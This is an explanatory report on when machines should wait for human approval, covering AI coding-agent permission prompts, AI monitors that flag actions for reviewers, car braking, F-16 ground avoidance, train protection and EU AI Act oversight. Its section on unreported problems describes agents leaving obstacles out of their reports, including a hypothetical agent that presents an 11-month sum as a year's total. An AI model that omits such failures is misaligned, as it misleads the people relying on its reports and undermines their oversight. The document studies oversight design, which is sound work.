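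The senator's office also asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the worker was in Michigan, and the staff without US licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection also seems unlikely because Waymo's typical delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker made the mistake.

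A company could make such mistakes less likely by keeping the car stopped unless two people agree that the signals are off. This would double the work for each request, so it makes sense only where a wrong "No" could kill someone. In the school bus case, a needless wait would have delayed an empty car by about a minute.

### Permission prompts from AI agents

AI agents that write software pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. One developer may have to answer many requests from one agent, or from several running at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", a form of alert fatigue in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

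The company published usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

| What users do | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Reject a plan that the agent proposes | 39% of plans |
| Have ever turned prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Start with prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

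If nearly all the commands are safe, even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so an approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove that people are careless. The figure for plans suggests that users read some requests closely, but the two rates are not directly comparable, since people may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with an agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

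The drop is consistent with alert fatigue, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was announcing a replacement for the prompts. Even so, more than six in seven testers approved a command that the researchers considered obviously dangerous, so prompts would be a dependable safeguard only if ordinary users were far more careful than the testers.

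Reading every prompt properly also takes time, since Anthropic estimates that there are dozens or hundreds a day. A developer who spent 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts would spend 50 minutes a day on them. If she ran four agents that each produced 200 prompts, approvals would take her more than three hours a day, and each agent would often have to wait while she dealt with another.

The replacement, called auto mode, uses a second AI system to review each action and block the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so a tired person checking after the automated review would have caught very few more, at least with these commands. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team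 plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users are less likely to approve each step themselves. The Decoder, a news site, reported from Anthropic's data that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

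Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people comfortable with automatic approval from the start may also have been more likely to keep using the product. A user who works this way gets fewer pointless requests, but she has to notice problems herself, and interrupting the agent does not restore a file it has already deleted. If she runs several agents, she can watch only one closely at a time.

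### Flags for a human reviewer

Another approach is to let agents work while a monitor, which may itself be an AI system, flags suspicious actions for a person to review. The reviewers then have the same workload problem as the remote staff for driverless cars. Computer security teams already do this kind of work. According to a 2023 industry survey that Conklin and colleagues cite, these teams get an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false. At one minute per alert, reading them all would take about 75 hours, or more than nine people working eight-hour days.

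AI analysis can add to the reviewer's load if each alert comes with a long explanation. Conklin and colleagues propose matching the number of flags to what the reviewer can handle at the time. Their system estimates the risk of each case and how busy the reviewer is, then chooses among four responses: handling the case automatically, showing the reviewer only the riskiest step, asking for a full review, or passing the case to outside experts. When the reviewer is busy, fewer low-risk cases reach her. The system records the cases it handles alone and regularly sends her some to check, so she can find its mistakes and stay in practice. The design is sensible but untested, and it depends on estimating the risk correctly.

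Data from Anthropic suggest that reviewers of AI agents would also see many flags for each serious problem. The company used an AI model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The model looked for harm at least as bad as deleting data from a live database, caused by an action the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

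A reviewer looking for harm of that kind would therefore find one case in every 16 to 42 flagged sessions. The system may have correctly flagged the other sessions for less serious reasons. The gap between the two modes is only weak evidence that auto mode is safer, since users chose their mode and may have used each for different work.

### Problems that an agent does not report

All these arrangements depend on a request or a flag reaching a person. A tank's level gauge is separate from the pump that fills the tank, so it can keep working when the pump fails. But an AI agent often reports on its own work, and if the report leaves out a problem, the user may have no other sign of it.

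In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

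Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and the file for June is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports the result as the year's total. The number looks plausible, and the manager, who is overseeing several other agents, has no reason to open the files. A permission prompt would not have helped, because reading files and adding numbers are harmless actions, and a monitor that checks for dangerous commands would probably not have flagged them.

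OpenAI's added instructions worked, which suggests that some omissions are easy to reduce by telling the agent to report whatever it could not do. But this still relies on the agent's own account. AI systems' explanations of their work often do not match how they reached the result, according to research that Conklin and colleagues cite. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a wider trend that makes relying on such accounts alone risky.

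A more reliable check uses evidence the agent did not write. In the sales example, ordinary software could count the files the agent opened and alert the manager if there were fewer than 12. To find problems that nobody wrote a check for, she can inspect the work itself in a random sample of finished tasks. If 5% of an agent's reports leave out a problem, and she always recognises one when she sees it, checking 20 tasks gives her a 64% chance of finding at least one. Checking 60 raises the chance to 95%, but with ten agents that each finish dozens of tasks a day, she may not have time to check that many for each one.

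## When should the machine act without waiting for a person?

Some hazards leave even an attentive operator too little time to respond, so engineers let the machine act by itself. In cars, fighter jets and British trains, engineers added automatic action to warnings that were not working well enough, so the two approaches can be compared to some extent on the same hazard. Automatic action has the better record in these cases, mainly because the danger was seconds away and a needless action usually did little damage. The case for it is weaker where a false detection could itself cause an accident.

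### Automatic braking in cars

Forward-collision warning alerts the driver when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Aukema, Berman and colleagues compared the two in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, using equipment records for 47 million US vehicles and police crash reports from 13 states.

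| Equipment | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Reduction in those with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 16% (13–20%) | 19% (13–25%) |
| Warning and automatic braking | 49% (48–50%) | 53% (51–54%) |

The reductions are relative to vehicles with neither system, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without either system, about 84 would still happen with a warning alone and 51 with both.

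The researchers had no reliable mileage records, so they estimated how much each group of cars was on the road by counting the crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Suppose cars without the equipment hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times for every 1,000 times another vehicle hit them from behind. If cars with the equipment hit the vehicle in front 510 times for every 1,000, the reduction is 49%.

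This method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking made a car more likely to be hit from behind. If braking raised that risk by 20%, the true reduction would be about 39%, still more than twice the reduction from a warning alone. Some of the gap may also come from better sensors in the cars with automatic braking. Those cars also gave warnings, so the study does not show how well braking works without a warning.

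A second study by the same partnership of carmakers and government covered 98 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. MITRE (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership, reported that the study again found a 49% reduction with automatic braking, rising from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. Automatic braking for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles reduced crashes with them by only 9%, though the first study had detected no effect.

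Lane-departure systems show a similar difference between warning and acting. Aukema and colleagues found no significant benefit from warnings alone, but cars that also steered back into the lane had 8% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

Large trucks are an exception. Those with forward-collision warning had 22% fewer crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which did the research, found a 12% reduction for trucks with automatic braking. The fleets may have differed in other ways, but professional drivers may also benefit more from a warning than ordinary drivers do.

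### Acting at the last moment in the F-16

Flying into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. The US Air Force tried six warning systems on the aircraft, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may pull the wrong way. Many warnings also came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the system off.

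In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It combines the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

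*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid a collision. This order makes sense because pilots might turn Auto GCAS off if it interfered with their missions, and it cannot prevent a crash when it is off.

To find out what would annoy pilots, the engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain at many angles and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. They generally did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, when a pilot who knew about the danger would almost certainly have pulled up.

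A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. The evidence is still ambiguous at that point, which causes false alarms. An automatic system can wait until there is hardly any doubt, so it can have both a high detection rate and a high predictive value.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is usually a safe assumption with less than a second left. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths is less certain, because it rests on an analysis of past accidents. Comparing accident rates before and after installation would give better evidence. The US Navy now plans to fit the system to two of its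 jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, engineers see no reason why airliners could not have a similar system, but pilots insist on keeping final authority. Manufacturers also design airliners for only about 2.5 times the force of gravity, so the system would have to act earlier than in a fighter, when the crew might still be about to pull up. It would therefore cause more needless manoeuvres.

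### Autopilots that fly the collision warning

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can carry out a resolution advisory by flying the aircraft to a safe vertical speed. The pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. If they are flying by hand, the flight director guides them through the same manoeuvre. A second function prevents some advisories. If a traffic alert occurs as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, the autopilot reduces the vertical speed early, so that the collision-avoidance system is less likely to predict a conflict.

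Airbus presents both functions as a remedy for pilots' poor compliance with resolution advisories. They should help, since an autopilot does not get startled or wait to see whether the advisory is necessary. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much they improve compliance. The EUROCONTROL study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, though only some of the Airbus aircraft would have had the function. Researchers could measure its effect by asking airlines which aircraft have it and using the radar recordings to compare those aircraft's responses with the others'.

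### Trains that passed red signals

British railways have used the Automatic Warning System since the 1950s. A magnet in the track, usually about 180 metres before a signal, triggers a bell in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it is not. If the driver does not press a button within two or three seconds of the horn, the system applies the brakes. Pressing the button silences the horn and displays a yellow and black disc as a reminder.

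The same horn sounds for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to prepare to stop, and for a red one. On a busy line, a driver may press a button to cancel the horn many times an hour while correctly continuing past yellow signals. Drivers can come to press it without thinking, which also cancels the automatic braking. The button press shows the system that the driver is awake, but the system doesn't check whether the train is slowing down.

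On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The driver had cancelled the warning horn at the red signal, as he had at the yellow signals before it. The public inquiry criticised his training and the signal's poor visibility, which low sunlight had probably made worse.

The government had already decided to require the Train Protection and Warning System, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2003. The system brakes a train that passes a protected signal at red, and the driver cannot prevent this by pressing a button in advance. It can also brake a train that approaches too fast. The first of two transmitters on the track starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second transmitter before the time is up. If the transmitters are 18 metres apart and the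 timer is set to one second, the system brakes any train going faster than about 40 mph.

The risk from trains passing red signals fell sharply in the following years, though the railways also improved signals and driver training. A very fast train may still reach the point of danger before the system can stop it, and some drivers have reset the system after it stopped them and carried on without contacting the signaller.

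### How process plants choose

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants often choose between an alarm and an automatic shutdown by calculating how much protection they need. One common method is layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a fault will occur, then multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails:

accidents per year = faults per year × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose the level control on the filling tank fails once in ten years, and the company will accept an overflow once in 5,000 years. The safeguards together may then fail no more than once in every 500 times they are needed.

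Engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. This is far more cautious than the nuclear handbook's 0.01% for a single alarm, because it also covers a faulty gauge, a stuck valve and an operator who does the wrong thing. If the company counted the alarm as one safeguard, it would need an automatic shutdown that fails no more than one time in 50.

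Engineers can count the alarm as protection only if the operator has enough time to respond. They compare the time from the alarm to the overflow with the time the operator needs to notice, diagnose and act, plus the time the valve takes to close. The woman with the filling tank had five minutes and used a little over three, but many companies don't count an alarm that leaves the operator less than about ten minutes. Without credit for her alarm, the shutdown would have to fail no more than one time in 500. Moving the alarm to 80% would give her enough time, but it would also cause more needless alarms.

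An automatic shutdown of this kind is called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensor, logic and valve, so that it still works if the ordinary control system fails. The industry grades it by how reliably it works when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

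The tank would need a level 1 shutdown if the alarm counted and a level 2 shutdown if it did not.

A petrol tank that overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England in December 2005 shows why safeguards need to be both independent and tested. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the operators' alarms, which relied on it, never sounded. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but it could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. The resulting explosion injured 43 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted reliance on human intervention among the weaknesses in the Toledo refinery's protection against overflows.

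### When automatic action causes the danger

A machine can act on bad data faster than a person can stop it. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew. The computers compared data from all three units, but their algorithm could not handle spikes that came about 1.2 seconds apart. MCAS on the 737 MAX had less protection because it relied on a single sensor.

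An automated system can also block an action that the operator is right to take. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its spoilers and reverse thrust were designed to work only when the system detected that the aircraft was on the ground, so that the crew could not deploy them in the air. The aircraft touched down lightly on one side, and the system did not detect the landing for about nine seconds. The crew could see that they had landed but could not override the system. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

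Two automatic systems may conflict as well. When Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 up to avoid the ground, it could put the jet in the path of another aircraft. Engineers developing a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions therefore gave it nine possible manoeuvres and worked on combining it with Auto GCAS.

Surprise is easier to reduce. Auto GCAS shows two arrows that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act. The 15 test pilots interviewed by Lyons and colleagues found this useful. But the researchers worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expected the system to save them. The interviews could not show whether ordinary pilots do this.

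Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes skill applies mainly to systems that take over routine work. An F-16 pilot still flies almost every manoeuvre, so a system that acts for a few seconds in an emergency should deprive the pilot of very little practice. An autopilot that flies every resolution advisory could erode skill more, because pilots get so few advisories. They would still need simulator practice for advisories that come when the autopilot is off.

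### When each argument holds

Whether the machine should wait for a person depends on how many of its mistakes she would catch and how many real hazards she would miss. Let v be the alert's predictive value, r the share of real hazards she would deal with in time, and s the share of false alarms she would correctly dismiss. L is the harm from a missed hazard and C the harm from a needless action. If the machine's action always works, it should act by itself when:

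v(1 − r)L > (1 − v)sC

The machine should act without waiting if the harm from the hazards the operator would miss is greater than the harm from the needless actions she would prevent. Suppose half the alerts are real, and she deals with 90% of the real ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones. The machine should then act by itself if a missed hazard is more than eight times as bad as a needless action. If she has so little time that she deals with only 10% of real hazards, it should act even if a missed hazard is slightly less bad than a needless action.

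| Situation | Time left | Harm from a needless action | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 diving at the ground | Under a second | A brief, harsh pull-up | The machine acts |
| Car closing on stopped traffic | A few seconds | The car behind may hit it | Warn the driver, then brake |
| Train about to pass a red signal | Seconds | A delay | The machine stops the train |
| Tank about to overflow | Minutes | Lost production, perhaps a damaged pump | An alarm, then an automatic shutdown |
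| Minor fault on take-off above V1 | Seconds | The aircraft may leave the runway | The crew continues |
| Patient with possible sepsis | Hours | Unneeded antibiotics | A clinician decides |

A lack of time is not enough to justify an automatic stop, because stopping can itself be dangerous. A stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft that has passed V1 during take-off may be unable to stop safely. The same applies to AI agents. Blocking a command to delete a file usually does little harm, but halting an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

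Many good systems both warn the operator and act automatically. A car, for example, warns the driver while she still has time to steer or brake more gently, and brakes on its own only when that time has run out. Designers can also let the operator cancel an automatic action, but cancelling should take more than a button press she could make out of habit.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

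Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state". But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

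The AI Act also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment knew the software was sometimes wrong, but most still missed the harmful medicine when the software failed to flag it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the law neglects other causes of the bias, such as the system's design and the conditions in which people use it.

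Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

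Aircraft, cars and trains have their own safety laws, so Article 14 will not apply to them directly. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. Lawmakers still have to reflect the AI Act's requirements in the rules for these products, and the new rules for machinery must apply by August 2028.

### Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments on people who oversee a system. The difference matters for each of Article 14's main requirements:

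| Requirement | What a checklist could ask | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Has the overseer had training? | How many of the system's errors she detects |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Has someone told her about it? | How often she accepts a wrong output |
| Override the output | Does she have a control for this? | Whether she uses it when she should |
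| Stop the system safely | Is there a stop button? | Whether the system reaches a safe state in time |

A checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it even if its overseer never notices an error. Experiments give much better evidence, but they take expertise and money, and the results may not apply after an update or in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

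A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on reaction time, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases in which a stop button is useless because a person cannot intervene in real time. DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft for public comment in August 2026, with a deadline of 7 October. If the response is positive, the European standards bodies can skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version, under an exceptional procedure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced to speed up the work. Until they publish the standard, companies have no agreed European test for compliance with Article 14.

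A convincing test of an overseer would need many planted errors. She would have to catch 29 in a row for testers to be 95% confident that she misses fewer than one in ten, and 299 in a row for fewer than one in 100. But planting that many in a short session would make errors seem common, so she would probably check more carefully than she does on an ordinary day.
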